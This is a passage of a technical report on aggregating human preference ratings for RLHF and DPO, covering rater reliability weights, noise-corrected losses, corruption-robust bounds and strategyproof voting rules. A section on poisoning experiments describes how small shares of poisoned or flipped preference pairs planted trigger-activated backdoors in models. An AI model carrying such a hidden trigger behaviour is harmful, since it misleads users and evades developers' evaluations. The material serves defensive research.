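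In simulations with 40% hostile raters, the typical error in a system's score was 9.2 points out of 100 with majority voting, 7.4 with partial credit and 5.9 with the ordinary Dawid-Skene method. With no hostile raters, majority voting and partial credit both had errors of about 4.5 points. With only three ratings per answer, majority voting had the smaller error. The order of the systems stayed almost entirely correct in all these cases. Even with 40% hostile raters, majority voting put 98.8% of the systems in the right order, compared with 99.8% for partial credit. A developer who only wants to know which of several clearly different models is best may therefore gain little from weighting.

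The main results on real people come from MT-Bench, a set of questions on which experts compared six chatbots. Majority voting and partial credit ranked the chatbots in the same order, but when Bonagiri and colleagues left out some raters, the ranks changed less under partial credit. Even a very stable ranking can be wrong, though, if most raters reward length.

### Too few answers, shared errors and bad majorities

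Reliability estimates need a long record for each rater. If people who are right 70% of the time each answer ten questions with known answers, about 15% of them will get at least nine right by chance, for a weight of 2.20 or more, and another 15% will get five or fewer right, for a weight of zero or less. In real data the answers are also uncertain, which makes the weights noisier. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* reports that the raters with the lowest scores in its first dataset were mostly people who had labelled very few comparisons. In Agarwal and colleagues' simulations without inverters, the plain Bradley-Terry model did better than the reliability models when comparisons were scarce. Partial credit also produced less stable rankings than majority voting in Bonagiri and colleagues' smallest dataset, which had two raters and 39 answers.

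The usual remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards a starting value. If a developer adds ten imaginary answers with 70% accuracy to everyone's record, nine out of ten becomes 16 out of 20, and the weight falls from 2.20 to 1.39. Five out of ten becomes 12 out of 20, and the weight rises from zero to 0.41. Agarwal and colleagues pull reliabilities towards zero, which treats a newcomer almost like a coin-flipper and gives little weight to honest people's first answers. Pulling towards the average gives those answers more weight, but it also lets a dismissed spammer who opens a new account start with an average weight.

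More data does not help when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose three careful people each find the better answer 80% of the time, and five others paste every comparison into the same chatbot, which finds it 70% of the time. The five votes contain only one independent opinion. When the three careful raters all disagree with the chatbot, they are right 96% of the time. But a method that weights each vote by the log-odds of its rater's accuracy, and treats all eight votes as independent, gives the chatbot's choice a total weight of 4.24 and the careful raters' choice 4.16, so it picks the chatbot's choice.

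That calculation assumes the method starts with the correct accuracies, and Dawid and Skene's method would do worse. The majority always matches the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot's five users begin with an estimated accuracy of 100%. The careful raters begin at 62%, the rate at which they agree with the chatbot. Further rounds don't change these mistaken estimates, because they already fit the votes. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors and may fail when raters share biases or influence one another. None of the three evaluations includes raters who use the same AI.

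A developer could look for groups of raters who make the same unusual choices and count each group as one vote, or model the source of the shared error. Factor-BT, one of the older models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, assumes that some choices depend on irrelevant features, such as an answer's position on the screen, and estimates how much each feature affects each rater. A developer could add length as a feature, but would have to decide beforehand that length is irrelevant, and some people sincerely prefer longer answers.

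If most raters are careless and choose at random, a smaller group of sincere raters still stands out, given enough comparisons, because random raters agree with one another only half the time and sincere raters agree more often. A majority that consistently answers wrongly is much worse, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability in the scaled Bradley-Terry model leaves all the predictions the same. If 60% of raters invert their preferences, the model fits the votes equally well whether it treats those raters or the other 40% as hostile. Agarwal and colleagues start all raters at a reliability of 0.8, which in effect assumes that the majority is sincere. Some of their fully simulated tests strain that assumption by drawing reliabilities evenly between −1 and 1, so that about half of the raters lean towards inverting their answers. With plenty of comparisons, the reliability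 models still ranked the items better than the unweighted ones did. But neither these tests nor Bonagiri and colleagues' simulations, which stop at 40% hostile raters, cover a clear majority of inverters.

Gold questions can show which group is which, since raters who invert every answer fail nearly all of them. Crowd-BT's inventors used known answers to set this model's starting values. Because the gold questions only have to distinguish the two groups, the developer needs far fewer than it would take to assess every rater. They won't expose colluders who answer obvious questions correctly and lie on the rest. Protecting against those raters requires methods with worst-case guarantees, which set a limit on the share of false answers and make no assumption about how the liars behave.

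### Honest minorities

All these methods estimate a rater's reliability partly from agreement with other raters, so they can misclassify people with unusual tastes as careless. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are sincere and 20 flip coins. As on the jumper pair, 70% of the sincere raters (56 people) prefer thorough answers and the other 24 prefer brief ones, and these preferences stay the same across comparisons. In half of the comparisons, sincere raters choose based on length. In the other half, one answer contains an error that each sincere rater has a 90% chance of spotting.

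| Group | Agreement with the majority when length matters | Agreement when one answer has an error | Overall estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 who prefer thorough answers | 100% | 90% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 24 who prefer brief answers | 0% | 90% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 20 who flip coins | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The people who like brief answers are as careful as everyone else, but they get a lower weight than the coin-flippers. On the jumper pair, their 24 votes for B count slightly in favour of A. The developer wanted to recover the sincere 70% to 30% split but recorded a unanimous preference for A. These people's votes also count against the answers they choose in the comparisons with factual errors, where their judgement is good.

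The RGPO paper describes its estimated true preference as a statistical summary that does not force a single objectively correct answer on every comparison. But the method still picks one winner per comparison before training begins, just like the simple vote it replaces. If 30% of raters prefer B and A wins, their dissent affects training only by lowering the weight of A's win. This is a sensible way to treat dissent about factual errors, but on questions of taste it removes a preference that the developer may want the model to serve.

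This risk also appears in tests on subjective labelling tasks. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares several common methods of removing spammers. Many were almost equally good at identifying spam, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest people who disagreed with the majority. Under most methods, removing more raters reduced the variety of opinions without making spam detection more accurate. Most methods handled simulated spammers who clicked at random much better than those who always gave the same answer. Honest people vary their answers with the question, so on subjective tasks they often look more random than spammers do, and a filter for randomness may remove honest people instead of spammers.

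One response is to weight raters by how consistently they answer hidden repeat questions, instead of by how often they agree with other raters. This avoids penalizing sincere raters who prefer brief answers, but it still doesn't detect outsourced answers.

Another approach is to drop the assumption of one true answer and estimate separate true labels for the majority and minority parts of a population, as *NUTMEG* (2025) does. In its simulations, anyone could give spam answers, so some of the minority's unusual labels were real opinions and others were noise. As the two groups disagreed on more questions, the standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered both groups' views. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from zero to 25%. It also had trouble when too few members of the minority labelled the same item.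 If a group makes up 5% of raters and five people judge each comparison, only about 2% of comparisons will have two or more raters from that group.

Developers also need a way to find the groups. Age, gender and politics may be poor guides, as they were for the PluriHarms harm scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping people by how often they agree with one another. It notes that low agreement is common in subjective work, citing a dataset of emotion labels with a Cohen's kappa of 27%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. In the jumper example, this approach could separate the 56 people who like thorough answers from the 24 who like brief ones, and the coin-flippers would fit neither group. The developer could then assess each person against others with similar tastes, and decide openly how much each group should count. But 24 people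 who paste their comparisons into a chatbot that favours brief answers would form the same kind of group, and the developer could not tell from the votes alone which of the two it had found.

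## Training methods that tolerate a limited share of false answers

Reliability weights require a record of who gave each answer, which some preference datasets lack. A developer can still protect a model using only the overall share of false answers. If the false answers are random, an estimate of that share is enough to remove their effect on average, but if an adversary chooses which answers to falsify, the developer needs an upper bound on the share and can only limit the damage.

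### Correcting for random flips

A coin-flipper's answer matches the one they would have given sincerely half of the time. If 20% of raters flip coins, 10% of all answers are therefore the opposite of the sincere one. This share is the flip rate, e. With p as the share of sincere preferences for A, the recorded share is

P = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (P − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the jumper pair, the formula gives (0.66 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.70. The earlier correction based on the sincere share s gives the same result, because 1 − 2e equals s when all the insincere raters flip coins. The flip-rate version also works for raters who always report the opposite of their preference. If 20% of raters do that, e is 0.20, A wins 62% of comparisons, and the formula again gives 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. A developer who has estimated s from gold questions or hidden repeats therefore also needs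 to know how the insincere raters behave to choose e.

Most preference data has too few votes on each pair to correct pairs one by one, so developers correct the training loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss on the recorded label − e · loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected loss on the noisy record equals the ordinary loss on the sincere one. Suppose a sincere rater would have chosen A. The recorded choice is then A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the terms containing the loss on B cancel. The coefficients of the loss on A add up to (1 − e)² − e², or 1 − 2e, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves the ordinary loss on A.

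When a model scores A 0.85 above B, the ordinary loss is 0.36 for a vote for A and 1.20 for a vote for B. The corrected losses at e = 10% are 0.25 and 1.31. Their average over the noisy 66% to 34% vote is 0.61, the same as the average ordinary loss over the sincere 70% to 30% vote. The correction works for both reward models and DPO.

However, it makes training more sensitive to chance. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error for a log-linear model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. If e is the flip rate, flips increase the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data to reach the same bound. At a flip rate of 10%, the developer needs 56% more comparisons, and at 40%, 25 times as many. The proof assumes that the developer knows e, that e is the same for every comparison, and that the starting model writes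 varied enough answers.

The extra sensitivity comes from how hard each comparison pushes the model. In ordinary DPO, a vote pushes the model towards the chosen answer with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of that vote, so the push weakens as that probability rises. The corrected loss adds e/(1 − 2e) to every push, or 0.125 at e = 10%, even when the recorded label is wrong. When A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, votes for A push with a strength of 0.425 and votes for B with 0.825. These pushes balance if 66% of the votes are for A, because 0.66 × 0.425 equals 0.34 × 0.825. If a pair has only one vote, no opposing vote balances the added push, and the corrected loss keeps falling as the score gap grows. The method therefore depends on the model learning from many similar comparisons at once.

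### What a wrong flip rate does

The table applies several values of e to the jumper pair and to a pair on which 95% of sincere raters agree. The true flip rate is 10% in every row. The DPO factor is again calculated with β = 0.1.

| Assumed e | Jumper pair: estimated share preferring A | Score difference | DPO odds factor | Clear pair: estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 0.66 | 760 | 86% |
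| 5% | 68% | 0.74 | 1,700 | 90% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 95% |
| 20% | 77% | 1.19 | 150,000 | 110% |
| 25% | 82% | 1.52 | 3.8 million | 122% |

Underestimating e leaves the result between the raw vote and the truth. If the estimate is too high, the correction overshoots, and it fails first on the clearest pairs, where it can produce a share such as 110%. No score difference can represent that share, so training would widen the score gap until something else stopped it, such as a limit on training steps. A low guess is therefore safer when a developer is unsure of e.

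Published noise rates don't narrow the choice of e much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. On the jumper pair, the DPO factor at one end of that range is almost 90 times that at the other. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that estimates more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. But such rates can include honest disagreement, so they may overstate e.

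Chowdhury and colleagues chose e for the same Anthropic dataset by training models with values of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and measuring their accuracy on held-out comparisons. The 10% setting gave the highest accuracy. This is a reasonable way to pick a setting, but it doesn't measure the flip rate, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on how much higher it scores.

### How robust versions of DPO perform

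Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss on film reviews. The language model GPT-2 Large completed the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier decided which of two completions was more positive. They then flipped 40% of the preferences in the training data. In a second test, they trained models on the Anthropic dataset without adding noise and had AI judges compare the models' answers with the ones human raters had chosen.

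| Training loss | Film reviews: average positivity (0 to 1) | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large: improvement in win rate | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B: improvement in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.88 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Corrected DPO | 0.99 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The improvements are relative to each model before preference training. With 40% of the labels flipped, the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. The correction helped less when the researchers applied it to a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, scoring 0.94, compared with 0.78 without correction and 0.99 on clean data. The film-review test suits the method because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. The dialogue results are closer to real use but show smaller gains. All of these are early results on models that are now old.

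Conservative DPO, the weakest method in the table, adds e times the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. On the jumper pair with e = 10%, its loss is lowest when the model predicts that 62.8% of raters choose A, which is even further from 70% than the raw vote. *PORT* (2026) describes this method as provably robust when noise is bounded, but Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it biases the result. Its one practical advantage is that a single vote can't push the model's prediction above 90%, so no score gap grows without limit.

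Ordinary DPO can also tolerate many randomly flipped labels if the only aim is to rank answers correctly. Im and Li prove, for a simplified model of the data, that the share of new pairs ranked wrongly stays near zero at flip rates approaching 50%, if preferred and rejected answers are well separated and there are enough examples. With less separation, the data needed rises steeply. Random flips still shrink the differences between answers' scores, even when the ranking is correct.

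When the flip rate exceeds 50%, most of the recorded preferences are wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares its method with ordinary DPO and another robust version, Dr.DPO, at simulated flip rates of 30% and 60%. All three methods performed worse as the flip rate rose.

Other methods try to identify doubtful comparisons instead of correcting for an overall rate of false answers. According to *PORT*, Filtered DPO scores both responses with a separate reward model and discards pairs where the chosen response doesn't score sufficiently higher, while Dr.DPO gives suspect pairs less weight. Neither method can distinguish a false answer from an honest minority opinion by the vote alone.

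The larger problem is that insincere answers may not be random, and a method that assumes the wrong kind of noise can be worse than no protection. In the earlier example where 20% of raters always choose the longer answer, correcting for a 10% flip rate raises A's share of the vote from 76% to 82.5%, even further from the sincere 70%. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a similar error by flipping preferences according to answer length, so that the data favours shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on held-out comparisons.

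*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) relaxes the assumption of one fixed flip rate by giving each comparison its own flip probability, which a classifier estimates from features of the prompt and responses. But the developer has to choose features that predict false answers without also predicting unusual tastes.

### When an adversary chooses which answers to alter

Suppose an adversary can alter up to 10% of the votes on the jumper pair. If the recorded share is 66%, the sincere share could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, and the score difference anywhere from 0.24 to 1.15. Collecting more votes doesn't narrow these ranges if the adversary always controls a tenth of them. If votes are instead flipped at random at a rate of 10%, the developer can recover the sincere share of 70% exactly with enough data.

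In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) prove how much damage an adversary can do to RLHF. The adversary sees the entire dataset and rewrites up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, changing the recorded choice, the features of the answers, or both. The developer knows ε but not which comparisons were changed.

Their method first fits a reward model, drops the fraction ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and refits the model on the rest. It repeats these steps until the fit barely improves. It then considers all the reward models that fit the data nearly as well. Under the two weaker assumptions below, it chooses a *policy* (the behaviour that training produces) that does well even if the least favourable of those reward models is right. The guarantee limits how far this policy's average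 true score can fall below that of the best policy, or of another target policy. How the limit grows with ε depends on what the dataset covers.

| Assumption about the data | How the limit grows with ε |
|---|---|
| The compared responses differ along every feature that could affect the score | Almost in proportion to ε |
| The data covers the differences that matter for the target policy | As ε^(1/4), when ε is small |
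| The data also represents the target policy's average features well | As √ε |

If the corrupted share ε falls from 16% to 1%, a limit proportional to ε falls to a sixteenth of its value, one proportional to √ε falls to a quarter, and one proportional to ε^(1/4) only halves. Good coverage of the possible answers therefore matters a great deal. It is the hardest condition to meet, because a dataset of polite, similar answers omits many of the ways answers can differ.

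The guarantee describes how its limits grow with the false share, ε, and doesn't provide a safety margin for a chatbot. It assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the dataset is large, with a required size that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². The limits also multiply ε by quantities that depend on the number of features. With 100 features, one step per task and every unknown constant set to one, the √ε limit is 1,000√ε. Scores in this setting lie between −10 and 10, so the limit is uninformative unless the false share is below 0.04%. Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in preliminary simulations of a grid world and left language models to future work.

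Dropping unlikely answers also introduces error when every rater is sincere. If 100 sincere raters prefer A to B by 70 to 30 and the developer allows for 10% corruption, the method removes ten votes for B, because votes for B are the least likely ones. A's share rises to 78%. The developer accepts this error to protect against a worse one. The guarantee covers strategic raters as well as hostile ones, but it doesn't discourage either from misreporting. That requires a strategyproof rule, under which no rater can gain by misreporting.

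Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead drop the pairs whose labels would do the most harm if flipped. In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the direction of training by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers' features differ, so the developer can calculate it for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false. If at most K labels are false, the developer removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect. An adversary can still flip labels among the remaining pairs, but each flip has a limited effect. A softer version gives the high-impact pairs less weight rather than removing them.

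In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained model's probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attack flipped the pairs with the most potential impact, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the soft version and 0.018 for full removal. This attack favours the defence because it targets the pairs that the defence removes.

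A second attack steered the model towards a chosen target. For this test, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model to all the methods. Removal reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118, about 9%, and the soft version reduced it by about 5%. The added protection against an attacker with a specific aim was therefore modest.

Choosing K poses the same difficulty as choosing e, but it is safer to err in the opposite direction. If the true number of flips exceeds K, the guarantee fails. If K is too large, the developer discards good data, and in the experiments with fewer flips, that loss could outweigh the harm from the attack. The proofs cover only log-linear models, although Yang and colleagues also report preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

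### Results from poisoning experiments

Researchers have also tested how much a deliberate attack, known as data poisoning, can change a model. *SAFER* (2025) describes an early experiment from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data gave a DPO-trained model a harmful backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In another experiment from that year, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

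*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises two further results from 2024. In one, flipped labels taught a model to write unusually long answers after a trigger word. In the other, tests with a benchmark called PoisonBench showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and its effect across a wide range of models, so a small increase in the share could change the outputs disproportionately.

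Newer results are more mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers used DPO to train two open models, Pythia and Qwen, on preference pairs of which 10% were poisoned. Pythia learned to favour the attacker's answer on 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen on 99.6%. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. This may be because DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make it write the preferred one. A 2025 theoretical analysis, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), found that an attacker may need to add a large number of false comparisons to mislead RLHF.

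These results probably differ partly because the attackers had different aims. Changing a model's response to one trigger takes less influence than changing its behaviour on all prompts. An ordinary rater could also do less than these small shares suggest. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3% is only 300 answers, but an attacker who can pick any 300 labels has far more power than a contractor, who sees only assigned pairs and usually can't write the prompts.

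The guarantee for RLHF also covers only the average score, so it can miss a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt out of 10,000, a model that fails completely on those prompts lowers its average score by at most 0.01% of the possible range. Developers who worry about backdoors therefore need to search for specific behaviours as well as limit the average damage.

### A sincere minority and a few trusted ratings

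Reliability models cannot distinguish a majority that answers sincerely from one that reverses its answers unless some correct answers are known. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that no method can guarantee to find the reliable raters from the ratings alone if they make up fewer than half of the group. Dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of answers but apply it to different items, so that the two groups differ only in which items they rate highly. A few ratings from someone the developer trusts are then enough to identify the reliable group.

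In this setting, raters score items from 0 to 1, and a manager wants to find the best ones, say the top 10%. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The others can answer however they like and collude, and they may know everything about how the reliable raters behave. The manager also rates a small random selection of items.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. It estimates each rater's list of top items, including items the rater never saw, by looking for lists that fit the recorded scores and follow only a few distinct patterns across raters. Reliable raters broadly agree, so their lists should look alike. Every list has the same maximum length, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving high scores to half of all items.
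2. It compares the lists with the manager's own ratings, averages the lists that match best, and uses this average to select the final items.

If 200 of 1,000 raters are reliable, at most five separate groups of that size can exist. The manager therefore needs relatively few trusted ratings to distinguish between the handful of candidates.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, where ε is now the manager's chosen tolerance. If β is the fraction of items to select, the required work grows as

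ratings per rater: 1/(β·α³·ε⁴)
ratings by the manager: 1/(β·ε²), times a logarithmic factor

When there are as many items as raters, neither the number of ratings per rater nor the number of trusted ratings needed from the manager depends on the size of the project. But each rater may have to give a very large number of ratings. To select the top 10% of items with a tolerance of 0.1 when 80% of raters are reliable, the first formula gives about 195,000 ratings per rater, before multiplying by an unknown constant. With 40% reliable, it gives eight times as many. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this requirement is probably higher than necessary, whereas the number of trusted ratings is close to the minimum possible. The theorem shows that recovery from a sincere minority is possible, but it isn't a practical plan for a rating project.

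It also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking. They can be harsher or more lenient than the manager and can make many mistakes. A rater who matches the manager's yes-or-no judgement only 60% of the time still counts as reliable, although the guaranteed limit on the error is then three times as high as it would be if reliable raters always matched the manager. Sincere raters with different tastes don't count as reliable, however carefully they read. If the manager prefers thorough answers, this excludes the people who like the brief answer about the jumper. Choosing who gives the trusted ratings for preference data therefore partly means choosing whose preferences the model should serve.

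The theorem covers scores for individual items, so a developer who collects comparisons would need to adapt it. Steinhardt and colleagues also have the manager rate last, so that dishonest raters cannot adjust their answers based on the manager's trusted ratings.

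## Why strategic raters misreport and which aggregation rules resist it

An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many raters' answers into one score, ranking or trained model. Some rules reward misreporting, so the choice of rule affects how many false answers raters give. Methods that tolerate false answers don't account for this effect, because they take the answers as given.

Suppose five raters each have an ideal level of detail for a chatbot's answers, on a scale from 0 (as brief as possible) to 1 (as thorough as possible). Their ideals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. If everyone reports sincerely and the developer takes the average, the result is 0.40. The rater at 0.6 can do better by reporting 1.0, which raises the average to 0.48 and reduces its distance from their ideal from 0.20 to 0.12.

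The other raters can respond in the same way. If the raters at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 report 0 and the other two report 1, the average returns to 0.40, and no rater can move it closer to their own ideal by changing only their own report. But the developer now sees two groups at opposite ends of the scale, when the raters' true ideals all lie within 0.4 of each other.

If the developer takes the median (the middle report) instead, the result is 0.4 whether the rater at 0.6 reports 0.6 or 1.0. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which pulls the result further from their ideal. Similarly, a rater below 0.4 can only push the result up, away from their ideal, and the rater at 0.4 already has what they want. No rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, so the median is strategyproof. This holds for any number of raters, as long as each has one ideal value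 and likes results less the further they are from it.

The drawback is that the median gives a sincere strong preference no more weight than an exaggerated one. If the last rater's ideal really were 1.0, the result would still be 0.4.

### Why comparisons invite misreporting

Raters who compare answers don't report an ideal value, and they have little reason to lie when a single pair is considered alone. If the developer adopts whichever of the two answers gets more votes, voting for the one you like less can't help you and may hurt you. But developers use the votes to train a reward model, which generalises, so a vote on one pair also changes the scores of answers to other prompts.

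For example, a very simple reward model might learn only how much to reward the longer answer, using 100 comparisons. If raters chose the longer answer 55 times, the weight is ln(55/45) = 0.20. In this example, one rater cast ten of the 100 votes, sincerely choosing the longer answer four times and the shorter one six times. If this rater had always chosen the shorter answer, the longer one would have won 51 comparisons and the weight would have been 0.04. With β = 0.1, DPO would then have multiplied the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 instead of 7.4.

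The rater doesn't have to use the answers they vote for, so the four false votes affect them only through the trained model. A real reward model has many parameters and can learn that people want detail in some situations and brevity in others, so a false vote mostly affects similar prompts. The rater still has the same incentive to misreport, but it is weaker for prompts unlike the one they voted on.

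### The Borda count inside a reward model

Raters can also gain by misreporting on a single prompt if it has more than two possible answers. This is because reward models are linked to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that ranking answers by their fitted Bradley-Terry scores gives the same order as the Borda count. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, standard RLHF therefore chooses the Borda winner.

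If raters compare every pair equally often and each answer has its own score, the model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's total wins against all its rivals. Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more recorded wins must have a higher score.

Raters can exploit this. Suppose there are 80 sincere raters, 20 strategic ones, and a third answer about the jumper, C, which says only to take it to a dry cleaner. As before, 56 of the sincere raters prefer A and 24 prefer B. The 20 strategic raters also prefer B, and everybody likes C least. The table shows each answer's wins if every rater votes on all three pairs.

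| Answer | Wins if all 100 vote sincerely | Wins if the 20 strategic raters vote for C over A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56 against B + 100 against C = 156 | 56 + 80 = 136 |
| B | 44 against A + 100 against C = 144 | 44 + 100 = 144 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

Voting theorists call this tactic burying. The 20 raters answer truthfully when comparing A with B, so A still wins that comparison by 56 to 44. They lie only when comparing A with C, yet this moves A's fitted score from 0.24 above B's to 0.14 below it. With β = 0.1, a DPO factor of 11 in favour of A becomes a factor of almost 4 in favour of B. Gold questions wouldn't expose the lie, because C contains no error.

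### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Other rules can stop this particular tactic, but Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that no reasonable rule of the usual kind can stop them all. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and choose one winner. It assumes that:

- at least three alternatives can win
- voters may hold any ranking of the alternatives
- the rule does not use chance.

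If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks the same voter's favourite.

Strategyproof rules become possible when any of these assumptions is dropped. With only two possible winners, a majority vote is strategyproof. The median is strategyproof because voters are assumed to hold only certain rankings. For example, someone whose ideal is 0.6 cannot prefer 0.2 to 0.5.

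Adding a lottery to an aggregation rule gives only limited protection against misreporting. *Fully sincere voting* (Wolitzky, 2009) summarises a 1978 result by Gibbard that the only strategyproof rules using a lottery are mixtures of two types. One type follows the choice of a randomly picked voter, and the other limits the outcome to two fixed alternatives.

The theorem proves only that, for some combination of votes, a voter could gain by lying. It does not show how often such combinations occur or whether the voter would recognise one.

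### What strategic raters can do to RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to preference data. Each of k raters makes n comparisons between answers. An answer has d features, such as length or warmth, and each rater has a weight for every feature. A rater's reward from an answer is the weighted sum of its features, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Strategic raters answer as if they had different weights, but they can't choose which pairs they see. The aim is to train the model that gives raters the highest average reward, or *social welfare*.

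Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates the raters' rewards and looks for the model with the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that this method isn't strategyproof. Call the example's two features brevity and warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. An answer with half a unit of each feature gives each rater a reward of 0.5, for a total of 1. An answer with 0.75 units of brevity and no warmth gives a total of only 0.75, so the method picks the first.

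Now the rater who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, reporting a weight of −1 for it. The first answer's reported total drops to 0.5, and the second answer wins with 0.75. By lying, this rater raises their own real reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to zero.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method for raters with diverse tastes that maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. Suppose the other rater gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Sincere reports again favour the first answer, which gives both raters 0.5. The lie makes the first answer appear to give the liar nothing, so the method switches to the second, even though the liar was no worse off than the other rater under the first. Both examples assume unlimited data, so better estimates wouldn't solve the problem.

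In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the total reward. In one version of the proof's example, 100 sincere raters each have a weight of 0.01 on a feature that only the first answer has, and together they would get a reward of 0.99 from that answer. The strategic rater would get 0.1 from the second answer and nothing from the first. This rater falsely claims a weight of 1 on a third feature, which no rater values and which the second answer has plenty of. The second answer's reported total becomes 0.995, so it wins, and the true total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.1. If the strategic rater's gain is smaller, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole amount.

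But in this example, the liar can report a preference as strong as those of the other 100 raters combined. The sincere raters are almost indifferent and would each choose the first answer over the second in only 50.2% of comparisons. A developer could reduce the harm by capping the strength of any one rater's preferences, though this would understate some that are real. In standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, a single rater among 101 would also have much less influence.

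### The price of a strategyproof method

Strategyproof replacements for these methods can fall far short of the best possible social welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of that optimum, where k is the number of raters. This limit is 20% with five raters and 1% with 100.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem in which each candidate is an answer and each voter is a rater. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would give a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

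Suppose the method always follows the same one of five raters, the dictator. The other four may all rank the dictator's favourite last and share a different favourite, which the dictator ranks second. The dictator's favourite then gives a total reward of about 1, while the other answer would have given almost 5. A method limited to two fixed answers can do just as badly, since both may be worth almost nothing to every rater.

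Following a randomly chosen rater's choice doesn't avoid the loss. If each of the five raters has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the lottery always picks someone's favourite, worth a total of about 1, and never the shared second choice, worth almost 5.

Real raters will rarely disagree in this way. If all five have the same tastes, following any one of them serves them all. The result rules out a strategyproof method that works well for every possible group of raters, so a useful method has to assume something about the problem.

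### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a trained model can set each feature of its answers independently, at any average level within a fixed range, so its answers could, for example, become warmer without becoming longer. Because each rater wants either more or less of each feature, a median resists strategic misreporting.

Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

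1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Find all the weights that could plausibly have produced each rater's choices, given the amount of data.
3. Choose one plausible set of weights for each rater and take the median for every feature. Repeat this for all possible choices to get the full range of plausible medians.
4. Score every possible model by its average reward under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
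5. Train the model with the highest score.

Suppose five raters' weights on detail are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.06, so a rule that maximises the average would make answers as detailed as possible. If the rater at −0.4 reports −1.0, the average becomes −0.06 and the model writes as briefly as possible. The median is 0.1 in both cases.

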